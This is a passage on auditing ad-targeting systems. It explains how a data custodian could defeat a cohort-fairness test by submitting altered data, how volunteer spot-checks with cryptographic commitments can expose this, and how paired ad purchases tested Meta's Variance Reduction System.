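A custodian can defeat the test by submitting cohort numbers that differ from the ones it gives out. If it replaces half of them with random ones, a true excess of 12 points will be measured as about 6, and the cohort will wrongly pass a test that allows up to ten points. The encrypted count will still be correct for the submitted data, even though nobody uses that data.

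Volunteers can help check the custodian's submission without sharing any sensitive labels. Under a system like FLoC, they could read their cohort numbers from their own browsers and give them to the auditor. The custodian would first have to commit to its submission, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each row, and then reveal the volunteers' rows for comparison. If it had altered 5% of rows at random, 100 volunteers would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one change. If it had altered 1%, the chance would be 63%. The custodian must not know in advance who the volunteers are, and the auditor needs proof that the same rows went into the count.

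For systems that can't be checked this way, an auditor can test the live product. Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical ads on Meta's platform, one with the Variance Reduction System and one without. The system reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person. Tests like this can't confirm the totals that Meta sent to Guidehouse, but they would probably reveal a system that didn't work in practice.
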